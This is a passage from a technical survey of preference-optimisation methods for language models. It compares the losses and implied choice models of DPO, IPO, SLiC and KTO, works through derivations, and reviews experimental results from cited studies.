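Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, keep the Bradley–Terry model and address uncertainty about the rewards instead. They train several DPO-style policies on separate parts of the dataset and combine them by taking the lowest of their adjusted probabilities for each response. A response that one policy favours because of a stray label gains little unless the other policies favour it too. But a good response stays down if a stray label pushes it down in one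 policy. The method consistently improved on DPO for three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and also worked well for one with 34 billion. DPO can therefore be improved without replacing the Bradley–Terry model, but the method also changes the loss and the way the model generates text, so the gain may not come only from better handling of scarce labels.

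## IPO: optimising a bounded win rate

Better labels or a regularised reward model can keep DPO's reward gaps finite, but Azar and colleagues instead remove the unbounded log-odds. Their method, Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), keeps the ΨPO objective and sets Ψ to the identity function, Ψ(p) = p, so it uses preference probabilities directly. Raising a response's preference probability from 99% to 99.9% now adds 0.009 to its score, while raising it from 50% to 90% adds 0.4.

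With this choice of Ψ, the score of a response is its average win rate,

w(y) = average over opponents y′ drawn from μ of p(y ≻ y′),

and training maximises

average of w(y) under π − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The general ΨPO solution then becomes π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(w(y)/τ). Every win rate lies between 0 and 1, so training can change the odds between two responses by a factor of at most e^(1/τ). The limit is 1.1 for τ = 10 and 2.7 for τ = 1, even if all annotators agree. For τ = 0.1 it is about 22,000, so the bound barely constrains the policy when the penalty is weak.

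A developer could maximise this objective by reinforcement learning, with w(y) as the reward, but would have to estimate a win rate for every response the policy produces. Azar and colleagues instead wanted a loss that, like DPO's, works directly on labelled pairs.

### From unknown win rates to single labels

The derivation starts in the same way as DPO's:

1. Take the logarithm of the solution for two responses and subtract. The normalising constant cancels, which leaves h(y, y′) = (w(y) − w(y′))/τ for every pair.
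2. A policy that satisfies all these equations at once is optimal. To search for it, square the errors and average them over pairs drawn from μ: L(π) = average of [h(y, y′) − (w(y) − w(y′))/τ]².
3. Nobody knows the win rates, so replace their difference by a single label I(y, y′), which is 1 if the annotator picks y and 0 otherwise. The loss becomes the average of [h(y, y′) − I(y, y′)/τ]².

The optimal policy brings the loss in step 2 to zero. Azar and colleagues prove that no other policy does so if the reference policy, the trained policy and μ all give positive probability to the same responses. The loss is quadratic in the policy's logits, the numbers that a softmax turns into probabilities. Adding the same constant to all the logits is the only change that never affects the loss, and it doesn't change the policy either.

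Proposition 3 of Azar and colleagues shows that the two losses in step 3 differ only by a constant, so the same policy minimises both, even though the average label can differ from the difference in win rates. Suppose there are two responses, equally likely under μ, and 80% of annotators prefer y to the other. Half of y's opponents are y itself, against which it scores 0.5, so its win rate is 0.65. The other response has a win rate of 0.35. The difference is 0.3, but the label averages 0.8.

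To see why, let a(y) = log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), so that h(y, y′) = a(y) − a(y′). Expanding both squares gives the same h² term, and the squared targets don't depend on the policy, so we only need to show that h times the target has the same average in both cases.

For a fixed y, the opponent y′ is a fresh draw from μ, so the label I averages w(y). For a fixed y′, the label averages 1 − w(y′). The average of h · I is therefore the average of a(y)w(y) − a(y)(1 − w(y)), which is the average of a(y)(2w(y) − 1).

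With win rates, the average of (a(y) − a(y′))(w(y) − w(y′)) is twice the average of a(y)w(y), minus twice the product of the averages of a and w. The average of w is 1/2, because two draws from the same distribution are equally likely to win. The expression therefore again equals the average of a(y)(2w(y) − 1).

Both calculations need the two responses to be independent draws from the same μ. If the choice of opponent depends on y, the label's average is y's win rate against the opponents paired with it, not against μ. If the two responses come from different distributions, the average win rate need not be 1/2. A developer breaks the condition by pairing the best response to each prompt with the worst, or a new model's answer with an old model's.

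For example, in the earlier population of ten annotators, six prefer a to b, six prefer b to c, and all ten prefer a to c. With uniform μ the win rates are 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, so IPO's gap between a and c should be 0.4/τ. If the developer never collects labels comparing a with c, the policy can fit the other two pairs exactly, with a gap of 0.1/τ for each. The gap between a and c is then 0.2/τ, half what it should be, however many labels the developer collects on the other pairs.

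### The loss in practice

Each stored comparison supplies two terms, one with y_w first and a label of 1, and one with y_l first and a label of 0. Their average is

½[(h − 1/τ)² + h²] = (h − 1/(2τ))² + a constant,

where h is the log-ratio gap between y_w and y_l. Azar and colleagues drop the constant and minimise the average of (h − 1/(2τ))² over the dataset. (They also multiply it by τ, which doesn't move the minimum but gives the loss the same initial slope in h for every τ.) The loss pulls h towards 1/(2τ) from both sides.

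In the example with two responses and a uniform reference policy, a policy trained with IPO produces y with probability σ(0.5/τ) if everyone prefers y and σ(0.3/τ) if 80% do. If the dataset holds only one label and it favours y, the probability is σ(0.5/τ) in both cases. If the label instead comes from one of the 20% who prefer the other response, the probability is σ(−0.5/τ).

| τ | 80% prefer y, share known | One label, for y | One label, against y |
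|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95.3% | 99.3% | 0.7% |
| 1 | 57.4% | 62.2% | 37.8% |
| 10 | 50.7% | 51.2% | 48.8% |

IPO therefore bounds the sampling error but does not remove it. The error hardly matters at τ = 10, but at τ = 0.1 one unrepresentative label pushes the probability of the response that most people prefer close to zero, much as it would under DPO.

The one-label targets are correct on average. Four labels in five set a target gap of 0.5/τ and one in five sets a target of −0.5/τ, so the average target is 0.3/τ. If a network can't distinguish between many similar prompts that have one label each, it learns this average.

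IPO's finite targets made a clear difference in the bandit experiments of Azar and colleagues. On the three labels that led DPO to choose a every time, IPO's optimum for τ = 1 is 45% a, 32% b and 23% c. With 1,000 equally good responses, both methods failed to find the uniform policy at low τ, but IPO came close to it as τ rose. With 100 responses, IPO needed a fraction of DPO's comparisons to approach the uniform policy at every τ tested. The last two tests favour IPO, however, because the correct answer was the reference policy itself. They don't measure how well IPO learns when some responses are better than others.

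### The same ranking as DPO

IPO's derivation does not assume Bradley–Terry. Even when that assumption fails, IPO and DPO rank responses identically if each response can take any score, the two responses in each pair are drawn independently from μ, the share of annotators who prefer each response in a pair is known, and DPO has a finite optimum.

At the minimum of the Bradley–Terry loss, a tiny change in one response's score r(y) must leave the loss unchanged. Setting the derivative to zero gives

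w(y) = average over y′ drawn from μ of σ(r(y) − r(y′)).

The left side is the actual average win rate of y, and the right side is the win rate the fitted model predicts. The right side is the same increasing function of the score r(y) for every response, so a response with a higher average win rate has a higher score. In DPO that score is τ log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), up to a constant. Both methods therefore raise the probability of the same responses most, relative to the reference policy, even if the preferences form a cycle.

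*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) reproduces a proof of this result for reward models and credits it to Siththaranjan and colleagues (2024). *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves the result for DPO and notes that IPO uses the same quantity as its objective. When μ is uniform, the ranking matches that of the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) says the rule favours responses with the largest expected advantage over a randomly drawn candidate. It also notes that reward learning in practice only approximates the rule, because comparisons are sparse and one parametric function must cover all prompts.

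For the ten annotators, with τ = 1 and uniform μ and reference policy, DPO produces responses a, b and c with probabilities of 66%, 25% and 9%, while IPO produces them with probabilities of 40%, 33% and 27%. Most of this difference comes from scale. Near 50%, log-odds rise four times as fast as the probability, so the same τ acts as a much stronger penalty in IPO. With τ = 0.25, IPO's probabilities are 61%, 27% and 12%. Comparing the methods at equal τ can therefore suggest that IPO stays closer to the reference policy than it has to.

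Azar and colleagues report one experiment in which the two methods chose different responses. They used four responses with these preference probabilities:

| Response | Against 1 | Against 2 | Against 3 | Against 4 | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.4975 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.3775 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.4375 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.6875 |

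With τ = 0.1 and a uniform reference policy, they report that IPO picked response 4 and DPO picked response 1. They attribute DPO's choice to the 99% preference for response 1 over response 2.

That result conflicts with the score equation. Every response in the table sometimes beats every other, so DPO has a finite optimum. With uniform μ, the fitted Bradley–Terry strengths are about 1, 0.59, 0.77 and 2.34, and for τ = 0.1 DPO should produce response 4 more than 99.9% of the time and IPO should produce it 78% of the time. Even ΨPO with log-odds, which averages the 99% preference directly, favours response 4, with an average of 0.82 against 0.60 for response 1. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the experiment is poor evidence that the Bradley–Terry assumption leads DPO to a different best response.

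### What the bound leaves free

Rho (2025), in *Margin Adaptive DPO*, describes IPO as targeting the same implied reward gap of 1/2 whether the annotator saw a slight improvement or an obvious one. Under Bradley–Terry, a gap of 1/2 corresponds to a 62% preference. DPO has the same target for a single pair if the developer softens its label from 1 to 0.62. Rho argues that IPO therefore overstates close preferences and understates clear ones. This is accurate for isolated pairs with one label. When a pair has many labels, IPO understates every preference except an even split, because its average target in reward units, p − 1/2, is smaller in magnitude than the log-odds.

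Jiang, Huang and Wei (2024) observe in *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* that IPO, like DPO, controls only the ratio between two probabilities and doesn't keep each probability close to its value under the reference policy.

Azar and colleagues give an example of this. The reference policy is uniform over three responses, but μ covers only the first two. If everyone prefers the first response and τ = 1, a policy with probabilities of 62%, 38% and 0% minimises the IPO loss, and so does one with 6.2%, 3.8% and 90%. Their uniqueness proof excludes such cases by assuming that μ covers everything the reference policy can produce. This assumption may be true of the process that generates the responses, but a dataset with two responses per prompt leaves nearly all possible responses uncompared.

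Machine translation offers a practical example. Berger, Exel and colleagues (2024), in *Post-edits Are Preferences Too*, built preference pairs from machine translations and the versions that human editors had corrected. They assumed that the edited version is always better, and chose IPO because such preferences are deterministic. They trained Tower-Base, a multilingual language model, and scored its translations with XCOMET-XXL, an automatic quality measure on which higher is better. These are the scores without reference translations:

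| Training | English to German | English to Russian |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.75 | 65.07 |
| IPO | 97.18 | 72.90 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 97.01 | 93.55 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then IPO | 97.48 | 94.40 |

Before training, the model often translated its instructions into Russian and ignored the source text. IPO alone did little to fix this. Berger and colleagues explain that preference optimisation re-ranks responses but need not make the preferred one likely, so if both translations start out improbable, they can stay improbable. Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of the edited version directly. Part of the shortfall may also come from the data, because editors had left 57% of the Russian training examples unchanged. Two identical texts have h = 0 under any policy, so these pairs provide no training signal for IPO. The study did not include DPO, so it can't show whether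 IPO suited these preferences better than DPO would have.

Reaching IPO's target doesn't always make the preferred response more likely than the rejected one. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, trained Pythia-2.8B with DPO. At the point of lowest validation loss, the policy had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference policy ranked wrongly. They show that IPO has a similar limitation. With τ = 0.1, IPO's target multiplies the odds in favour of the preferred response by e^5, or about 148. If the reference policy makes the rejected response 1,000 times as likely as the preferred one, it's still almost seven times as likely after perfect training. This follows from the penalty, which is meant to preserve some of the reference policy's judgement but applies equally when that judgement is wrong.

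For the same reason, IPO can make a good policy worse. Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Preference Optimization*, prove that under mild assumptions a large family of losses, including DPO and IPO, can't improve the policy on some prompts while leaving it unchanged on prompts where it was already optimal. They call a policy optimal if its probabilities reproduce the annotators' preferences under Bradley–Terry. In one of their examples, the optimal probabilities for three responses are 60%, 30% and 10%. If the reference policy already has these probabilities, IPO with τ = 1 and uniform μ changes them to 65%, 28% and 7%. The loss falls whenever h moves towards the preferred response, even if the reference policy already favours that response by the right amount.

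Hu and colleagues also confirm IPO's main advantage over DPO, which is that it still moves towards the reference policy as τ grows when there is one labelled pair per prompt. They object that both methods collapse onto one response as τ approaches zero, instead of reaching the optimal probabilities. That objection concerns the limit, whereas at τ = 0.21 IPO assigns probabilities of 60.1%, 29.9% and 10.0% in their three-response example, where μ and the reference policy are both uniform.

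A bounded win rate still depends on the opponents. Chen, He and colleagues (2026) prove in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* that no fixed μ guarantees that IPO ranks a response first when it beats every other response more than half the time. If response 2 in the table of four responses made up 70% of μ and the others 10% each, response 1 would have an average win rate of 0.79 and response 4 only 0.73, although response 4 beats each of its rivals 75% of the time. If preferences satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, as they do under Bradley–Terry, changing μ cannot change the order of the responses, but it can still change the gaps between them. Chen and colleagues find that sampling better responses more often can widen these gaps.

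### Comparisons on language models

Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025) provide the clearest test of IPO's loss in *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*. They trained a 770-million-parameter T5 model to summarise Reddit posts using either DPO's logistic loss or IPO's squared loss, each with and without the reference policy. They tried three penalty settings for each variant and used Gemini 1.0 Ultra to compare the summaries with those of the starting model.

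All four variants improved at a similar rate at first. Both versions with the logistic loss peaked at about 2,000 steps and then collapsed, while both versions with the squared loss stayed near their peak. Removing the reference policy made the squared-loss version perform slightly but consistently worse. Since the logistic-loss versions collapsed with or without a reference policy, the shape of the loss seems to be responsible.

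The log-ratio gaps at the end of training fit this explanation, averaging about 73 for DPO and 4.7 for IPO. Both methods made the preferred and the rejected responses less likely, but IPO's finite target made the drop much smaller.

Agarwal and colleagues attribute the difference to curvature. Once DPO's gap is large, its loss is almost flat, so policies with very different gaps have nearly the same loss. The squared loss has the same curvature everywhere, so missing the target by a given amount always adds the same loss. They prove that a policy with nearly minimal loss is close to a benchmark policy, though the guarantee weakens as curvature falls. But each loss has its own benchmark, and the theorem doesn't show which benchmark people would prefer. The squared loss corresponds to a choice model in which the preference probability rises linearly with the reward difference, which Agarwal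 and colleagues call less realistic than Bradley–Terry. Their results therefore support IPO as a more stable way to train, but don't show that it models people's choices better.

In the over-optimisation study by Rafailov and colleagues, IPO was likewise stable for the largest model, though not for the smallest.

Rho's results point in the other direction, suggesting that DPO was considerably stronger than IPO, although he did not compare the two directly. He trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on Reddit summaries using LoRA, which updates a small set of added parameters. His own method, MADPO, trains a reward model first and uses it to strengthen the signal from close pairs and weaken it for clear ones. A language model judged 1,000 pairs of summaries in both orders, and a win counted only when the two verdicts agreed. MADPO's win rate minus its loss rate was 65 to 68 percentage points against IPO,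 depending on the sampling temperature, and 31 to 35 points against DPO. Rho attributes IPO's weaker performance to its uniform target.

The settings may also matter. Rho tuned the penalty for all methods over 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, which correspond to IPO target gaps of 50, 10 and 5. Agarwal and colleagues tried gaps of 10, 2 and 1 and found no significant difference between them. Rho did not test the two smaller gaps, at which IPO stays closest to the reference policy. The two studies also differ in model size, in how they updated the parameters, and in what they compared. Agarwal and colleagues followed the policies through a long run in which DPO collapsed. DPO might look good in a run that ends before the collapse.

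Newer methods also use IPO as a component. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) includes a variant based on IPO, on the grounds that its preferences are bounded while DPO's implied reward can outgrow the KL penalty. The paper adds that IPO can model cyclic preferences. IPO's objective is well defined for them, but it reduces each response to one number, its average win rate. If a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each 60% of the time, all three have an average win rate of 50% under uniform μ, and IPO leaves the reference policy unchanged.

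## What hinge, squared and prospect-theory losses assume about human choice

A loss can imply a choice model even if its derivation doesn't specify one. IPO is derived without one, but Agarwal and colleagues match its squared loss to a choice model in which the preference probability rises linearly with the reward difference. We can find the implied model by calculating the reward difference that minimises the expected loss when a given share of annotators prefer one response.

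### One formula for DPO, IPO and SLiC

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, showed that several methods minimise the average of f(u) over labelled pairs. Here u = τh is the implied reward gap between the preferred and the rejected response, and f is a convex function. DPO uses the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−u)). IPO uses a squared loss, and SLiC uses the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − u). (The original SLiC, short for Sequence Likelihood Calibration, has no reference policy in its hinge term and adds an ordinary language-modelling loss.)

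The formula treats reward learning as classification. The model predicts which of two responses the annotator picked, and the loss f replaces the count of wrong predictions. Tang and colleagues require f to slope downwards at u = 0, so that training starts by favouring the preferred response. RLHF and DPO are known to share an optimum, and Tang and colleagues extend this result to every such f, provided the reward model uses the same f.

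They make no assumption about how annotators choose. But a loss that depends only on the difference between two rewards still relies on a single score for each response, and they note that maximising a reward presupposes a ranking of all responses.

The smooth losses in this family behave alike close to the reference policy, because a short stretch of any smooth curve resembles a parabola. The parabola that best matches DPO's loss at u = 0 has its minimum at u = 2, while IPO's minimum is at u = 1/2. This explains why IPO with τ = 0.25 came close to DPO with τ = 1 in the earlier example with ten annotators.

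### How to find the implied link

The statistician Leonard Savage studied losses that are lowest, on average, for forecasters who report honest probabilities. If a forecaster states a probability q for an event whose true probability is p, a loss is proper when its expected value is lowest at q = p. The log loss, which is −log q if the event happens and −log(1 − q) if it doesn't, is proper. The absolute error, which is 1 − q if the event happens and q if it doesn't, isn't proper, because for an event with an 80% chance its expected value is lowest when the forecaster says 100%.

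A preference loss takes a reward gap instead of a probability, so we need one more step. If a share p of annotators prefer y, the expected loss for the pair is

p f(u) + (1 − p) f(−u).

Let u*(p) be the gap that minimizes the expected loss. If each p has a different u*, we can invert u* to recover p from the gap, and this inverse is the link function that the loss implies. If different values of p have the same u*, the loss implies no link function.

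For the exponential loss, f(u) = e^(−u), setting the derivative to zero gives (1 − p)e^u = pe^(−u), so u* is half the log-odds. For IPO's loss, (u − 1/2)², the same calculation gives u* = p − 1/2. The table adds two other losses that Tang and colleagues discuss.

| Loss | f(u) | u* at 80% | u* at 99% | u* at 100% | Implied link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | log(1 + e^(−u)) | 1.39 | 4.60 | infinite | σ(u) |
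| Exponential | e^(−u) | 0.69 | 2.30 | infinite | σ(2u) |
| Savage | 1/(1 + e^u)² | 1.39 | 4.60 | infinite | σ(u) |
| Squared (IPO) | (u − 1/2)² | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.50 | u + 1/2 |
| Truncated squared | max(0, 1 − u)² | 0.60 | 0.98 | 1 or more | (1 + u)/2 |
| Hinge (SLiC) | max(0, 1 − u) | 1 | 1 | 1 or more | none |

The exponential loss implies Bradley–Terry with a different unit of reward. On a single pair, it produces the same log-ratio gap as DPO with τ twice as large.

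The Savage loss implies the same link as DPO, but it never exceeds 1, whereas DPO's loss grows without limit as the policy favours the rejected response more strongly. A developer can therefore use the Savage loss to make training less sensitive to wrong labels without changing the choice model. Tang and colleagues list the Savage loss among the convex losses, but it stops being convex once the rejected response leads by more than 0.69.

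### The linear link in IPO

IPO's link corresponds to annotators who compare two rewards with uniform noise between −1/2 and 1/2 added to the difference. If the true difference is 0.3, the noise reverses the choice 20% of the time. Once the true difference reaches 1/2, the noise can no longer reverse the choice.

If 60% prefer a to b and 60% prefer b to c, this model predicts that 70% prefer a to c, close to Bradley–Terry's 69.2%. If both shares are 80%, the two gaps of 0.3 add up to 0.6, and the model predicts that everyone prefers a to c, while Bradley–Terry predicts 94%.

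IPO doesn't recover this model exactly, even from annotators who follow it. In the second example, scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0 fit all three shares, but the squared loss also penalises gaps above 1/2, so it pulls a and c closer together. With equal numbers of comparisons on each pair, the gaps between neighbours shrink from 0.3 to 0.27, which lowers the corresponding shares from 80% to 77%. The truncated squared loss fits all three shares because it doesn't penalise a gap beyond its target. However, unlike IPO, it also doesn't correct a gap that grows too large.

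Changing the link function hardly helps when the error comes from giving each response a single score. The ten annotators' true shares are 60%, 60% and 100%. The linear link fits these as 70%, 70% and 90%, only slightly closer than Bradley–Terry's 72.5%, 72.5% and 87.5%.

### The hinge loss keeps only the majority

For a gap u between −1 and 1, the expected hinge loss is 1 − (2p − 1)u, where p is the share of annotators who prefer y. This is linear in u, so the loss is lowest at u = 1 if most annotators prefer y and at u = −1 if most prefer the other response. At p = 1/2, every gap in the range gives the same loss. p cannot be recovered from the best gap, because that gap is 1 whether 51% or 99% of annotators prefer y.

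In the example with two responses and a uniform reference policy, SLiC's hinge with τ = 1 gives the preferred response a probability of 73% whether 51% or 99% of annotators prefer it. If support falls from 51% to 49%, the probability drops to 27%. The hinge loss removes DPO's jump at certainty but creates another at an even split, where a few noisy labels can change which response has the majority.

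Tang and colleagues tested whether such differences affect quality. They trained an 11-billion-parameter preference model to act as the judge, relabelled a summarisation dataset with it, and trained policies with all six losses for 20,000 steps at a range of penalty strengths. Each loss reached about the same peak win rate at about the same KL divergence. The squared and truncated squared losses peaked near τ = 1 and most of the others near τ = 10. (Tang and colleagues write the squared loss as (u − 1)², so their τ for IPO is twice the one used here.)

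A second experiment used the original human labels, with the language model PaLM 2 as judge. The losses again performed about equally well, and τ mattered more than the choice of loss.

The hinge loss has no link function but did no worse, so these experiments give little reason to choose a loss by its implied choice model. However, they covered only summarisation, and win rates don't measure whether a policy reflects the size of a majority. The losses did differ on the three labels from Azar and colleagues' bandit experiment. With τ = 1, the logistic, exponential and Savage losses led to a policy that always chose response a, while the other three did not.

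### Reading a loss as a likelihood

In *Mind the Gap*, Mohri and Zhong (2026) derive a choice model from a loss more directly, by defining the probability of preferring the first response as exp(−f(u)). Minimising the average loss is then the same as maximising the likelihood of the labels. For the logistic loss, the preference probability is σ(u), as expected.

Under the hinge loss, the two responses' probabilities of winning don't add up to 1. When the responses are equally good, u is 0 and each has a probability of e^(−1), or 0.37, for a sum of 0.74. Annotators who decline to choose could account for the missing 26%, but not for the sum at u = 1, where the probabilities are 1 and 0.14 and add up to 1.14. For IPO's loss, the sum is already 1.56 at u = 0. The exponential loss also gives a sum of 0.74 at u = 0, but its sum always stays below 1, so it could describe annotators who sometimes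 abstain.

Dividing both probabilities by their sum would produce a valid choice model, but minimizing the original loss would not fit that model. For IPO, the result is σ(2u), which is Bradley–Terry again. When 80% of annotators prefer a response, IPO's loss is minimized at u = 0.3, where σ(2u) is only 65%. The linear link gives 80% at that point, so it better describes what IPO learns.

Mohri and Zhong use their definition in a theorem that links a regularised reward objective to ranking losses. The theorem assumes that annotators follow the defined model, but no population can follow it when the loss is the hinge or IPO's loss. Their main results, on whether a loss orders pairs correctly, do not use the definition.

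A choice model can explicitly allow abstention. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, replaced Bradley–Terry in DPO with two models that include ties. In one, published by Rao and Kupper in 1967, an annotator declares a tie when the perceived difference is below a threshold α. The chance that a response wins is σ(u − α), where u is its reward minus the other response's. With α = log 3, equally good responses tie half the time and each wins a quarter of the time.

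Chen, Yang and colleagues built tied pairs for translation from outputs with nearly equal automatic quality scores. When they added these pairs to ordinary DPO, with the slightly higher-scoring translation as the winner, quality fell. Versions of DPO that model ties could use the pairs without this drop, because a tie label pulls the gap between the two responses' implicit rewards towards zero. If every label is a win for the same response, however, the optimal gap is still infinite.

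### KTO and prospect theory

A different proposal starts from psychology. Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed in 1979 and extended in 1992, describes how people value uncertain outcomes. People judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point, and a loss affects them more than an equal gain. From experiments with monetary gambles, Tversky and Kahneman fitted the function

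v(z) = z^0.88 for a gain z, and v(−z) = −2.25 · z^0.88 for a loss z.

The exponent and the factor 2.25 are medians across individuals. A gain of $100 has a value of 57.5 and a loss of $100 has a value of −129.5, which is why many people refuse an even bet at these stakes.

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, turned this idea into a training method, Kahneman–Tversky Optimization. It doesn't need pairs. Each example is one response to a prompt, with a label of good or bad, such as a user's thumbs up or thumbs down. The loss works as follows:

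1. Compute the log-ratio of the response, r = log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)).
2. Subtract a reference point z₀, the KL divergence between the policy and the reference policy. The result is positive if training has raised this response by more than the average response the policy now produces.
3. For a good response, the loss is λ_D · (1 − σ(τ(r − z₀))). For a bad one, it is λ_U · σ(τ(r − z₀)).

The weights λ_D and λ_U set how heavily good and bad examples count, respectively. Here τ replaces the method's β, which controls how soon the loss flattens out and has a similar effect to τ in DPO.

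Computing z₀ exactly would require sampling from the policy during training. Ethayarajh and colleagues instead match each prompt in a batch with the response to another prompt, average the log-ratios and replace a negative average with zero. They acknowledge that this estimate is biased. They treat z₀ as a constant at each training step.

#### How far KTO departs from the fitted function

KTO keeps the reference point from prospect theory but changes most of the rest. Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced Tversky and Kahneman's power function with a logistic one because the exponent made training unstable. Under the power function, doubling any gain multiplies its value by 1.84. The logistic function levels off, so a large gain is worth hardly more than a moderate one.

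The default settings include no loss aversion, since both weights equal 1. For datasets with equal numbers of good and bad examples, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend setting λ_D to between 1 and 1.5 times λ_U, which gives good examples equal or greater weight. The weights also depend on an example's label, not on whether the response currently lies above or below the reference point. Prospect theory instead applies its factor of 2.25 to every outcome below the reference point.

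Prospect theory's value function was fitted to describe how people value money, while KTO applies its own value function to log-ratios. Ethayarajh and colleagues write that people almost certainly perceive the quality of text differently from how they perceive money.

#### Contradictory labels

With equal weights of 1, KTO's loss is the absolute error between the label and σ(τ(r − z₀)), which is not a proper loss. If a share q of annotators call a response good and q is above 50%, the expected loss at a fixed z₀ keeps falling as r rises. KTO therefore resembles the hinge loss in learning only the majority's judgment, but it has no finite optimal r. Unequal weights move the 50% threshold. With λ_D = 1.5 and λ_U = 1, a response needs only 40% approval for training to favour it. With λ_D = 1 and λ_U = 2.25, it would need 69%.

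Ethayarajh and colleagues prove a related theorem about two responses, *a* and *b*, where a majority prefers *a*. DPO's best policy can still favour *b* if the reference policy favours *b* strongly enough. For example, if 60% prefer *a*, τ is 1 and the reference policy's probability for *a* is 30%, DPO raises it to only 39%. For KTO, they label the preferred response in each comparison good and the other bad. An update with equal weights then always makes *a* more likely relative to *b*. They present this as a better worst case for KTO than for DPO.

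The same derivative has a drawback, which is that it never reaches zero at a finite gap. With two responses and long enough training, KTO would therefore give all the probability to a response that 51% prefer, whatever the value of τ. DPO avoids this because of the same penalty that keeps it favoring the minority's response when the reference policy is wrong.

In practice, KTO's updates shrink long before that point. Each example's weight is proportional to s(1 − s), where s = σ(τ(r − z₀)). This weight is largest at the reference point and almost zero far from it. A good response with τ(r − z₀) = −5 has a weight of 0.007 in KTO, while a pair with an implied reward gap of −5 has a weight of 0.993 in DPO. This limits the damage from wrong labels, but Ethayarajh and colleagues warn that KTO may also fail to learn from hard but correct examples.

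#### Tests of KTO

Ethayarajh and colleagues further trained an already fine-tuned version of the seven-billion-parameter Mistral model on UltraFeedback, a preference dataset labeled by a language model. They then tested it on school mathematics (GSM8K) and difficult reasoning tasks (BBH). Scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Training | GSM8K | BBH |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 |
| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 |
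| KTO, one response per prompt | 50.0 | 49.9 |
| KTO, z₀ fixed at zero | 49.5 | 49.0 |
| KTO, with DPO's logarithmic loss | 42.5 | 43.2 |
| KTO, bad examples weighted double | 47.0 | 30.5 |

Most of KTO's advantage disappeared when Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced its bounded loss with the logarithm that DPO uses. Removing the reference point had a smaller effect. Doubling the weight of bad examples, roughly the loss aversion people show with money, made BBH results much worse. Doubling the weight of good examples also lowered scores on both benchmarks. Because the labels came from a language model, the gains are not evidence that KTO matches human loss aversion. A simpler explanation is that a bounded loss is less sensitive to noisy labels.

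KTO scored lower than DPO on TydiQA, a test of question answering in several languages (31.2 versus 36.5). Human judges also compared answers from two other Mistral models, one trained with KTO and one with DPO, with reference answers from the OpenAssistant dataset. They preferred the KTO model's answer to the reference in 73% of 214 comparisons, and the DPO model's in 62% of 214.

KTO's clearest practical advantage is that it doesn't need paired preferences. With Llama-7B, Ethayarajh and colleagues could discard up to 90% of the good examples and KTO still outperformed DPO, once they raised λ_D to compensate. *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (2024) extends the loss to image generators, and *MR-Align* (2025) builds on it to make reasoning models more factual.

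### Separating the loss from the choice model

If several losses can share one link, developers may not need to derive a loss from a choice model. *DPO Unchained* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues for this view and divides DPO into three parts that a developer can choose independently: a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, which determines how to compute reward differences from the trained policy; a link function F; and a training loss f.

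Their main theorem pairs any strictly decreasing f with any strictly increasing F. For smooth functions, the proof runs as follows:

1. Let q = F(u) be the probability that the model assigns to the first response. Write the training loss in terms of q, as ℓ(q) = f(F⁻¹(q)). This is the charge when the annotator picks the first response.
2. Look for a second function m(q), the charge when the annotator picks the other response, such that pℓ(q) + (1 − p)m(q) is lowest at q = p.
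3. Setting the derivative to zero at q = p gives m′(q) = −qℓ′(q)/(1 − q). Integrating this always yields a suitable m, so ℓ and m together form a proper loss.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that a developer can ignore the choice model and work only with the penalty and the training loss. The theorem doesn't fully support this. When an annotator picks the other response, the loss in preference training is f(−u), not m(q). These losses agree, up to a constant, only if F is the link that f implies. Suppose annotators follow Thurstone's model and 80% prefer one response. DPO's logistic loss is minimised at a gap of 1.39, which corresponds to 92% under Thurstone's link. A proper loss that combines the two exists, but DPO does not minimise it, so the error from the wrong link remains.

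The framework is still useful for showing which losses are compatible with which choice models. It allows non-convex losses, and it allows annotators to abstain, since F(u) and F(−u) can sum to less than 1. This gives a meaning to the target margin γ in SimPO, whose loss is −log σ(u − γ). Here σ(u − γ) is the probability of winning in Rao and Kupper's model, where γ is the threshold for a tie.

IPO's squared loss falls outside the theorem because it rises again beyond its target, and the hinge loss falls outside it because it becomes flat. The choice models are also limited, because Zhou and colleagues derive F from conditions on how choice probabilities relate to one another, and those conditions again give each response a single score, which rules out majority cycles if nobody abstains.

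Zhou and colleagues tried one non-convex loss, which matches the exponential loss for well-ordered pairs but levels off at a ceiling for badly misordered ones. They trained a two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model with it and compared its answers with those of a model trained with the exponential loss. The non-convex loss won 53.0% of comparisons with a ceiling of 3, 54.5% with a ceiling of 6 and 44.6% with a ceiling of 10. These are averages over two runs, which is enough evidence that such a loss can work but not that it is better.

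## Training on vote shares and estimated probabilities

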